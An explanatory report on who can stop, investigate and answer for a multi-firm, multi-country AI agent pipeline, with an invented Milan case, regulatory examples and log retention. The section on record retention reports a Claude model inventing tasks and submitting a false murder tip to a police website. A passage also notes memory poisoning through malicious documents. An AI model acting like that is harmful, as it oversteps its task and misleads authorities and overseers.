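# Who answers when an AI agent's task crosses several firms and countries: stopping it, getting the logs, and allocating liability

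## How one agent task passes through firms in several countries

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. The model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a text. It produces only words, which the tools turn into actions. A chatbot asked about a late delivery writes a reply, but an agent with access to the right systems can look up the order, cancel it, place a new one and write to the supplier, perhaps with nobody reading anything but the final result.

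Few companies make all the parts that an agent's task needs. A company usually buys its agent from a software firm, which built it on a model that someone else trained. While it works, the agent may call services that other firms run on computers in yet another country. A task's pipeline is the chain of models, agents, tools and computers that it passes through. Each firm in the pipeline holds some of the records and has some of the control, and if the task destroys data or costs someone money, the firms may answer to different courts.

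### From one instruction to a chain of agents

Lawyers and engineers have no agreed definition of an agent. In *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a working group of more than twenty lawyers, academics and company representatives identified three features that matter to liability: how far the system runs without a human between instruction and outcome, how freely it plans, and how much it can change through its tools.

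*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, converts the model's text into actions and the results back into text for the next round. A firm other than the model's developer often writes the harness, so even a single agent can be the work of two companies.

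Larger tasks go to an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and passes parts of it to other agents. A handoff is any point at which one agent passes instructions or data to another agent or a tool. Anita Srinivasan points out in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the orchestrator picks the other agents while it runs, so no human chose the particular combination that did the work. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes, may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

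Technical standards make it easy to pick another firm's agent for a task but hard to see how that agent works. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) is a common format in which agents from different firms exchange tasks. A firm that offers an agent publishes a card, a small file with the agent's identity, abilities, address and login method. The caller also receives a task number, progress updates and the finished product. It does not receive the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, because A2A assumes that the other agent is opaque, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. This helps firms protect their methods, but if an investigator wants to know which model did the work, and in which country, the card may well be the only relevant record the caller has.

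### What each firm supplies, controls and can see

IMDA's working group listed the parties along this chain and what each does and does not control. The group meant its categories as archetypes, and one company can fill several of them. The table covers the categories most relevant here and adds a row for compute providers.

| Kind of firm | What it supplies | What it controls | What it cannot control or see |
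|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The language model | Training, safety tests, built-in limits, permitted uses | How others adapt the model, what users ask of it, the setting in which it acts |
| Tooling provider | A service the agent can call, such as a payment or file service | The tool's code, access rights, limits on the rate of use | When an agent will call the tool, and for what purpose |
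| System provider | The finished agent | Standing instructions, choice of tools, order of steps, points for human approval | How the deployer uses the agent, the quality of the deployer's data |
| Compute provider | Rented computers | The machines and the customer's account | Normally, the purpose of the work that runs on them |
| Deployer | The task, the data and the permissions | Which systems the agent may read, change or delete from | Design flaws in the agent, failures in other firms' tools |

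Such a table barely covers third parties, the people who are harmed by an agent but have no contract with the firms behind it. They can challenge a decision or seek a remedy afterwards, but IMDA identifies little else they can do.

The model developer has the most influence over how an agent behaves but knows the least about where it will be used, while the deployer knows the setting but can hardly change the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, gives the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot and its customers jointly produce the final agent, but HubSpot cannot foresee every use and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

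Who can intervene depends heavily on how the model reaches its users. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and takes customers' requests over the internet can cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the parameters, so anyone can run it without the developer. IMDA's group notes this contrast briefly in its annex. Once someone has downloaded the parameters, the developer cannot shut down that copy, and cannot see what it is doing unless the user reports back. Control passes to the firm that runs the copy, and physical control to the owner of the machines.

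That owner is missing from IMDA's chain. The group's worked example includes a cloud company, but only as the victim of a personal-assistant agent that breaks into its servers to fetch a document. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places compute providers between chipmakers and model developers, as sellers of the capacity on which others train and run models. Its map draws on more than 13,000 public documents and links about 9,700 organisations. The paper describes the result as more a network than a chain, with loops and with firms that are upstream of a partner in one deal and downstream in another. The map records only standing relationships that have been made public, so it cannot show which firms an orchestrator brought together for a particular task.

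### What changes at the edge of an organisation

Reid and colleagues classify multi-agent systems by the minimum level of governance that any two agents in them share. They use the term "singular governance" for systems in which one organisation governs every agent. A typical example is a company's internal help desk, where one agent sorts the requests, others reset passwords or grant access, and the company can inspect, restrict or withdraw any of them.

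Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment and accept common rules that they negotiate themselves or that a marketplace sets. These rules can define terms, require members to share logs, and set out in advance how members will settle disputes and who bears which loss. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because an international framework covers both countries.

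Open environments have no such framework. An agent there deals with counterparts on the public internet whose owners and motives it may be unable to establish. The tools can be just as obscure. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents. The share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. If a tool from a public directory secretly collects the data passing through it, there is nowhere to complain and no review board to remove it.

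Companies take several things for granted internally that they can't rely on when dealing with other firms, including a shared understanding of what data means. In an example from the Australian report, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange a record for coffee, with quantity 18 and delivery date 03-07-2026. On the buyer's side this means 18 bags on 7 March, while on the supplier's side it means 18 crates on 3 July. Neither agent has malfunctioned by its owner's standards, and neither owner has any reason to look for an error until the wrong order arrives.

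A firm's power to undo a mistake also stops at its own boundary. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, notices during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new one. Inside one company, a manager could reverse the entry, but here the seller can already act on the deal, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which works at human speed. Each firm also keeps its own logs, which are not linked to the other's by default, so neither can see what happened inside the other.

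The three tiers classify systems by the rules that bind agents to one another, not by how many firms or countries are behind each agent, which limits their use for questions of legal responsibility. If a company uses one agent that runs on a foreign vendor's model, Reid and colleagues treat the company and vendor as jointly deploying a single agent, so the system stays in the singular tier. A task can therefore belong to the most orderly tier and still depend on firms under three legal systems. Federated rules can also leave outsiders unprotected. As IMDA's group pointed out, a contract ordinarily binds and protects only the parties to it, so a marketplace's members can settle everything among themselves without improving an injured outsider's position.

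### Where the makers of agents are

The best count of who makes agents comes from Staufer and colleagues, who recorded 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Companies incorporated in the United States make 21 of them, Chinese companies make five, and the other four come from Germany (two), Norway and the Cayman Islands. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run their own models. Almost all the other agents rely mainly on the three American companies' GPT, Claude or Gemini models. So a European business that buys a ready-made agent will probably depend on an American firm even if the seller is European.

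The sample leans towards large firms, though, because Staufer and colleagues included only general-purpose products that had heavy public interest or a prominent or highly valued company behind them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, shows less concentration. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests on to many different models, the largest supplier had 19 per cent of use and no other reached 16. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the study's sample for 2025, and American ones 68. The two findings are compatible because the first covers finished products from big vendors, while the OpenRouter figures cover developers on a single platform who already choose among models. A firm that builds a specialist agent for others to call may well be one of those developers, in which case the buyer has much less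 reason to assume that the model comes from one of three American companies. Cloud computing is more concentrated than models by this measure, with three companies holding 63 per cent.

Tasks that pass between the agents of different firms are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian banks, insurers, marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Agents that faced the public mostly did narrow jobs under strict limits. The Index shows a similar pattern. Of its 30 agents, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting an agent to tools, while only six, all business products, support A2A, which connects agents to each other. It is therefore ordinary for an agent to use another firm's tool, but still new for it to work with another firm's agent. Neither source covers the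 whole market, and the Index is almost a year old in a market that changes every month. Some of the infrastructure for connecting different firms' agents is already in commercial use. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things and lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made the purchase.

### No duty, no proof, no reach

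An injured person can fail to get compensation for three quite different reasons, and discussions of AI agents often run them together.

There may be no law that makes anyone liable for what happened. Most of IMDA's group thought that existing law could deal with many cases, but they conceded that an agent might cause a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen, and that no one might then be liable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds harms that result from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor for the victim to pursue. Better evidence would not settle whether the victim should bear such a loss, because that is a choice for lawmakers.

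Even where the law makes a careless firm liable, the victim may be unable to prove which firm was careless, because records are missing or nobody can link one firm's records to another's. IMDA's group treated this problem of proof separately from the question of principle and called it acute, since cost, time or trade secrecy can make it impractical to establish the full facts. Srinivasan goes further and treats the lack of a trail between agents as the central problem.

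The court hearing the case may also have no power over the firm that owes the money or the firm that has the evidence. These can be separate firms, since a compute provider may owe the victim nothing yet hold the only record of what ran on its machines. The government papers are least helpful on this problem. IMDA's group worked mainly with Singapore law and left the fit with foreign legal systems for future study, and Reid and colleagues put questions of law outside their scope.

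It matters to distinguish the three problems because solving one can leave the others unsolved. Strict liability, which does not depend on proof of fault, can create a duty where there was none, but a judgment is worth little if the firm has no assets in a country that will enforce it. A rule that requires every firm to log its handoffs produces evidence, but that evidence may be held in a foreign data centre. Srinivasan's argument is weak here because her remedies (compulsory logs, verifiable identities for agents, and rules for sharing liability among developers) address proof and duty, and a country could adopt all of them without bringing a single foreign firm before its courts.

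### The Milan case

In this invented case, a company in Milan buys from suppliers abroad and stores files for private customers. It gives its agent a task that involves both its orders and those files. An Irish system provider supplies the agent, which runs on a model that a US developer built and hosts. During the task, the orchestrator selects a specialist agent from a firm in Singapore. That firm runs the specialist agent on a Chinese open-weight model, using computers it rents in Malaysia. The specialist agent calls a tool from an Indian firm.

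| Country | Role in the pipeline | What the firm can ordinarily see |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Deployer | Its own instruction, its own systems, the result |
| Ireland | System provider of the main agent | The orchestrator's steps, up to the handoff to Singapore |
| United States | Developer and host of the main agent's model | The text that goes into and comes out of its model |
| Singapore | System provider of the specialist agent, and operator of its model | The request it received, and what its own agent did with it |
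| China | Developer of the open-weight model | Nothing of this task |
| Malaysia | Compute provider | Which customer rented which machines, and when |
| India | Tooling provider | The calls that reached its tool |

The task wrongly cancels orders and deletes files that customers still wanted. The cancelled orders cost a supplier in Brazil €2.4 million. In Italy, 300 private customers lose personal files worth €2,000 each, or €600,000 in all, which brings the total loss to €3 million. The supplier and the customers have dealt only with the Milan company. They are third parties to the other six firms, and no common federated framework binds the seven firms. When the Milan company notices the damage, the pipeline is still running, and nobody yet knows where it went wrong.

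## Stopping a pipeline that is doing harm

When the Milan company discovers the cancelled orders and missing files, it needs to stop the agent before finding out who is to blame, because the agent is still running and may be cancelling more orders and deleting more files. Someone could interrupt the pipeline at six points, but the methods get less precise further from the task. The Milan company can revoke one agent's access to one file store, while the firm in Malaysia can do little except switch off its customer's machines.

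### Six stopping points

| Stopping point | Who can act | How fast | What else stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer's credentials | The deployer | Minutes, but some access may last about an hour | Other work that uses the same credentials | The agent's work on other firms' systems |
| The agent's account | The system provider | Minutes | The deployer's other agents on that account | Tasks already handed to another firm's agent |
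| The model service | The model developer, if it hosts the model | Minutes | Everything the system provider runs through that account | Agents on other models, and commands already sent |
| The tool | The tooling provider | Minutes | Other customers' work, if the provider shuts the whole tool | The agent, which may find another tool |
| The rented computers | The compute provider | Minutes, or weeks if it investigates first | Everything the customer runs on those machines | Copies on other computers |
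| The network | Internet providers and app stores, often at a regulator's request | Days | Lawful use of the service in that country | The service itself, for everyone elsewhere |

These times are rough and cover only the technical step, after someone has decided to take it. Reaching the right person at another firm and persuading them to act can take much longer.

The deployer should start with its own credentials, because it needs nobody's permission to revoke them. An agent often gets into a company's systems with a token, a temporary pass issued by a login service. Many systems check a token without contacting the login service again, so the token may keep working for an hour or so after the company revokes the agent's login. The company should therefore also block the agent's account inside the order system and the file store. If the agent was using an employee's login, the employee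 loses access too.

The system provider can shut down the orchestrator, but it should first cancel the tasks that the orchestrator has handed to other firms' agents. Otherwise, those agents may carry on with their last instructions. A2A, the protocol for passing tasks between different firms' agents, includes a command to cancel a task. The receiving firm's server has to attempt the cancellation but may reply that it can't stop the work at that stage.

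An agent needs its model for each new step of its plan, so a developer hosting the model can halt the agent by refusing its requests. But the developer can usually identify only the system provider's account, and suspending that account cuts off the agents of all the provider's customers. The agents may also keep running, because some system providers set up their software to switch to a second model when the first one fails. A tooling provider can be more selective by refusing one customer's calls, which prevents one kind of action, such as deleting files, and leaves the rest of the agent running.

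Compute providers can switch off a machine at once but rarely know what it is doing. In August 2025 Microsoft began reviewing press reports that Israel's military was using its cloud for mass surveillance. It examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's content. On 25 September, almost six weeks after the review began, the company announced that it had found evidence for parts of the reports, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* says Microsoft then blocked Israeli military units from using its technology.

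A host that receives a complaint about a runaway agent faces a simpler question than Microsoft did, but will have similar records to work from. Know-your-customer rules would give it the customer's verified name but would not show it what the agent is doing. If the host switches machines off, it should freeze rather than wipe them, because they may hold the only evidence of what the agent did.

### Why a developer cannot recall an open-weight model

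A developer can't shut down other people's copies of an open-weight model because the parameters are files, and the software that runs them doesn't need to contact the developer or connect to the internet.

If the developer deletes the files from its website, it prevents new downloads from that site, but this doesn't affect copies people already have or have uploaded elsewhere. The developer might try to terminate the licence, if the licence allows that, but it would then have to find the users and take them to court. It can also publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it.

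The word "recall" is therefore misleading when lawmakers apply it to open-weight models. For AI systems, Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. A developer that hosts its own model can disable it for everyone, but the developer of an open-weight model can only ask the people running copies to stop. That request would still fit the definition, because it aims to take the model out of service.

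DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, both runs a chatbot on its own servers and publishes model parameters for others to use. If it shut the chatbot down worldwide, a copy of R1 that a firm in Singapore had already downloaded would keep working.

### Who can order a stop

#### The European Union

On paper, the European Commission has the widest power over models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

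Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to "request" action as a power to require it where the Office finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk. That seems right, because Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply. A loss of €3 million from one task would hardly count as a systemic risk to the Union, so to use Article 93 in the Milan case, the Commission would probably have to show that the model's developer had broken its own duties under the Act.

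The power is available now. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the annotated text in the European Commission's *Article 93* shows no change to that article. The AI Office's exclusive competence and enforcement tools apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, that exclusive competence extends beyond models to AI systems only where the same provider or corporate group makes both. An agent that Google builds on its own Gemini model comes under the AI Office. The Milan company's agent comes from an Irish firm and its model from an American one, so the agent falls outside this rule.

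National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, are responsible for it. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, written before the Omnibus, expected them to do most of the investigating and enforcing under the Act. For now they have less to enforce than lawmakers planned, because the Omnibus postponed the duties on many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Even then, an agent that orders supplies and stores files probably won't count as high-risk, because the Act reserves that category mainly for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and for safety parts in products.

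Data protection authorities have a more direct power. Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows them to limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR too, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* noted that these were still under negotiation when the AI amendments became law. In the Milan case, Italy's authority, the Garante, could use this power over the 300 customers' files. It would have much less power over the cancelled orders, since a purchase between two companies involves little personal data.

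#### The United States and China

The United States has no general regulator with the power to switch off an AI service, though bills before Congress would create one. A company that wants an American firm to stop doing something can ask a court for an injunction. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge issue a temporary restraining order, normally for up to 14 days, without first hearing the other side. The judge can later replace it with a longer-lasting injunction.

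Such an order binds the parties to the case, their officers, employees, lawyers and agents (people or firms who act for them), and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. It binds only those who have actual notice of it. An injunction against the US model developer in the Milan case would bind its staff and could require them to suspend the Irish provider's account. The Singapore firm has no dealings with that developer, so an American judge could bind it only with jurisdiction over the firm itself.

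The US Treasury can impose sanctions without a lawsuit by putting a person or organisation on a list. American citizens and companies must then stop dealing with that person or organisation unless they have a licence. Export controls restrict the export of goods, software and technology, and their resale by foreign buyers. They can stop a data centre from getting more chips, but the chips it already has keep working. Governments use both tools for foreign policy and national security, and an injured company can't apply for either.

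China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) allow the authorities to suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a breach or commits a serious one. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, can tell other bodies to take technical measures to keep it out. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they offer no obvious way to stop a Chinese model that a Singapore firm is running in Malaysia for a customer in Europe.

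### Blocking access in one country

A national block prevents people in one country from reaching a service but leaves it running for everyone else. Italy's action against DeepSeek did not fully cut off access even within Italy.

DeepSeek released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind it for information. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It reasoned that they were plainly offering the service to people there, which is enough to bring a foreign firm under the GDPR.

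The Garante went from its first question to a final order in two days, which is remarkably quick for a regulator. But the one visible effect was the app's disappearance, and the companies had removed it themselves before the order. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* also describes the removal as voluntary. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the website still worked and existing users could still log in.

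The Garante announced the order in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) under a headline saying that it "blocks DeepSeek". Later that year, Alessandro Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that this was optimistic, since people who had already downloaded the app could still use it and anyone could use the website. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers to point out the breach. It could not require them to block the site, because Italian law provides for such blocks against pirated football and illegal betting but not against breaches of privacy. With no legal duty to act, the association did nothing, and the largest providers were not among its members.

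DeepSeek was more cooperative with another Italian regulator, which wanted something different. In January 2026 the competition authority closed an inquiry into the chatbot's invented answers after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings in Italian and technical work to reduce the errors. DeepSeek had to report on its progress within 120 days or risk a fine of up to €10 million, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). A year earlier, the company had denied entering the Italian market. The case is evidence that foreign firms will negotiate over warnings, but it is little evidence of whether DeepSeek would have obeyed an order to switch off.

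Malaysia and Indonesia did restrict access to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and got a response within weeks. People were using Grok on the social network X to make sexualised fake images of real people. The Malaysian regulator sent formal notices on 3 and 8 January 2026. In its replies, X relied mainly on users to report bad images, and the regulator found this inadequate and restricted access on 11 January, as SoyaCincau's *MCMC Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (2026) reported. Indonesia had announced its own restriction a day earlier. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) reported that the two countries were the first to act against Grok over the images.

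Malaysia met X on 21 January and had lifted its restriction on Grok by 23 January, after confirming new safety measures (Wong, 2026, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*). Indonesia lifted its restriction on 1 February with a written commitment from X, and reserved the right to suspend Grok again (RTHK, 2026, *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*). Neither restriction switched Grok off for users in other countries.

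The Grok blocks are a decent model for stopping harm that reaches people through an app or website, because a regulator can block local access and offer to restore it in return for changes. In the Milan case, the computers are in Malaysia and the victims are in Italy and Brazil, so stopping Malaysians from visiting a foreign website wouldn't help the victims. They would need an order making a Malaysian host switch off a machine whose effects are all abroad, and the Grok case doesn't show whether the regulator could or would issue one.

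### Cutting off a customer through its supplier

A supplier can withdraw a service from a customer wherever that customer is. Governments sometimes get a service withdrawn this way without having any power over the customer.

Nayara Energy is an Indian refiner majority-owned by Russian entities, including the oil company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended services to the company, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Staff lost their official email. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara called the suspension abrupt and unilateral, and complained that it could not reach its own data or use software it had fully paid for.

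Nayara sued, and the Delhi High Court issued notice of the case on 28 July. Rediff (2025) reported that Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, just before the hearing. Microsoft confirmed this and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. Nayara then withdrew its petition, with permission to return to court, according to Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* (2025). The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut off Nayara's services.

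An EU measure had in effect stopped office systems in India because they depended on an American company that also does business in Europe. But Nayara had bought the services from the company's Indian subsidiary, which it could sue at home. The case suggests that stopping an agent through its suppliers can cut off services quickly and very broadly, but that a customer who can go to a local court may get them restored within days.

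The dispute over the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes in The Hague, began when President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss service. An American supplier that serves a person under sanctions risks a fine of $1 million, and those responsible risk up to twenty years in prison, as *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* explains.

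Microsoft disputed at least part of the report. It said that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, made the same denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. These denials are compatible with Khan losing his account, because the court could keep its services while one official lost his, but they do not make clear who disconnected him.

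Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs on 10 February 2026 that the decision had been the ICC's and "not Microsoft's", since any customer can switch its own users on and off (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct this evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to a Register story in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. That correction makes it hard to maintain that the court acted alone.

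On 9 October 2026 the United States extended the sanctions to the whole International Criminal Court. This froze all the court's property in the United States or in American hands, subject to licences (Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026). American businesses have six months to end their ties with the court (Quell, *'Piece by piece': Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, 2026).

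Even so, the Treasury issued an exemption for information technology services, along with a 180-day licence for activities that keep the court operating, Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reported. The exemption may not cover everything the court buys, because its title, as listed by Mr. Sanctions, refers to "certain transactions" in telecommunications and enterprise software. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) had reported in September that Microsoft had already ended its cooperation with the court, but the claim rests on one defence lawyer quoted by the Russian news agency TASS, and I would not put much weight on it.

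Sanctions like these apply wherever a customer relies on an American supplier, and they can be as narrow as one email account. A customer with enough time can escape them by changing suppliers. In October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a German public company. Suppliers may also resist. Fortune reported that Smith has promised Microsoft will challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. European customers have reason to welcome that promise, but a supplier with such a policy might also fight an emergency order against a harmful agent.

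### Whom the Milan company should call

No firm can see the whole pipeline, so the order of the calls depends partly on who knows about whom.

1. The Milan company revokes the agent's credentials and blocks its accounts in the order system and the file store. It also warns the Brazilian supplier to disregard any further messages from the agent.
2. It calls the Irish provider, which cancels the task it passed to Singapore and then shuts down the orchestrator. The Irish firm can also supply the Singapore firm's name.
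3. It calls the Singapore firm directly, without waiting to hear whether the automatic cancellation worked. Only this firm can stop the specialist agent and leave everything else running, and only this firm knows both which tool the agent called and whose computers it runs on.
4. It asks the Indian firm to refuse further calls from that agent.
5. It turns to the US developer only if the Irish firm doesn't respond, and to the Malaysian host only if the Singapore firm doesn't, because either step could stop work for customers who have nothing to do with the problem.

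There is no point in calling the Chinese developer, which has no control over the Singapore firm's copy of its model.

Legal orders matter if someone refuses or fails to answer. The Garante has power over the Milan company and an American court has power over the US developer, but the Milan company already wants the agent stopped and the developer can affect only the orchestrator. The Singapore firm is harder to compel because it serves an Irish business and may offer nothing to people in Italy, so the argument the Garante used against DeepSeek might not apply to it. A court in Singapore could order the firm to stop, and a court in Malaysia could do the same to the host, if the Milan company can get a hearing in time.

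In the Milan case, the Irish and Singapore firms cooperate, and the pipeline stops the same day without any order. By then the €3 million is lost. No order could bring back the deleted files, retrieve data that has passed through the Indian tool to unknown places, or reach every other copy of the Chinese model.

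## Reconstructing which component did what

The Milan company knows its agent cancelled the wrong orders and deleted the wrong files, but it doesn't know why. The orchestrator may have misread the instruction, the specialist agent in Singapore may have chosen badly, or the Indian tool may have returned wrong data. To find out, an investigator has to follow the task from firm to firm, and each firm holds only its own log segment, the part of the record its systems produced.

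Some firms may be able to contribute very little to the reconstruction. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, that organisations routinely deploy language models without a traceable record of how the system produced an output, or a named person who answers for it.

### The records an investigator needs

For each handoff, the investigator needs to know which agent acted, for whom, with what authority, on what input and with what output. A record of the action's effect is just as useful, because it usually comes from a system the agent didn't control.

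| Record | What to look for | Who holds it in the Milan case |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | Its identity, model version and standing instructions | The Irish firm for the orchestrator, the Singapore firm for the specialist agent |
| For whom | The customer behind the request | The Milan company and the Irish firm; the Singapore firm may know only the Irish firm |
| With what authority | Permissions, spending limits, human approvals | The Milan company for access to its systems, the Irish firm for approval steps |
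| On what input | The exact request and any data sent with it | The sender and the receiver at each handoff |
| With what output | The exact reply, or the command to a tool | The same two firms, plus the US developer for the orchestrator's model |
| With what effect | What changed in the order system or the file store | The Milan company, and the Brazilian supplier for the cancellations it received |

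The log has to include the model's version and the instructions in force on the day of the task, as well as the model's name. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that developers change a model's parameters and safety layers after release, and deployers change its prompts and data, so the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one that runs a week later.

Examining one step at a time can also mislead investigators. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that individually authorised actions can combine to cause harm. A malicious document read during a routine search can also corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later, with nothing visibly wrong at either point. An investigator who asks only for the logs from the day of the damage would miss the cause.

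### How long the records last

The text that goes into and comes out of a hosted model is one of the most useful records, but the developer may not keep its copy for long. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's published default for its API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, was to keep this text for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic deleted it within 30 days but could keep text that broke its rules for up to two years. Google's Gemini API kept it for 55 days. Some business customers could arrange for OpenAI or Anthropic to keep nothing. Terms change and contracts differ, so the Milan company should ask at once which terms apply to the Irish firm's account. The Irish firm can keep its own copy for longer if it has set up its software to do so.

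Thirty days can easily pass before anyone outside the firm hears of a problem. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form, writing that it might have information about a case.

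Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation. The instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Claude left the name and contact fields empty. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, and only then did the police search the website's records and find the tip. They had held their part of the evidence all along, but they had no reason to look for it and no sender to ask.

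The delay arose partly because Anthropic's earlier reviews had concentrated on cybersecurity tests, and the company later widened them to other tasks with internet access, as Slashdot reported. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the tip and similar cases as minimal, which seems fair for a message that went into a spam folder. In a more serious case, though, the delay would matter a great deal for evidence. If the sender had been a small firm relying on a model provider's 30-day log, the provider would have deleted its copy about seven weeks before the police heard anything.

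The EU AI Act sets a longer minimum, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and supervise its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer.

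None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the date from before that amendment, 2 August 2026.

The Milan company's agent would probably fall outside these rules even in 2028, since it is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even if a high-risk agent did cause the damage, each provider or deployer would have to keep the logs under its own control, but the three articles don't require them to use a common identifier or check that their records match.

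### Joining the log segments

#### Trace identifiers

Engineers normally match entries in different logs using a trace identifier, a long random number that the first system creates and each later system copies into its own log. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a header that carries this number between services, along with the number of the step that made the request. If every firm logged both numbers, an investigator could search all the logs for one trace identifier and arrange the results as a tree, with each action under the one that triggered it.

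A matching number is good evidence that two entries belong to the same task but poor evidence of who wrote them, because anyone who sees the number can copy it. Trace Context also allows a firm to discard an incoming number at the edge of its network and start a new one. This is sensible for security, but it means the two firms' entries no longer share a number. The A2A task number can help here, since both the calling and receiving firms have it, but the receiving firm may hand work on under another number.

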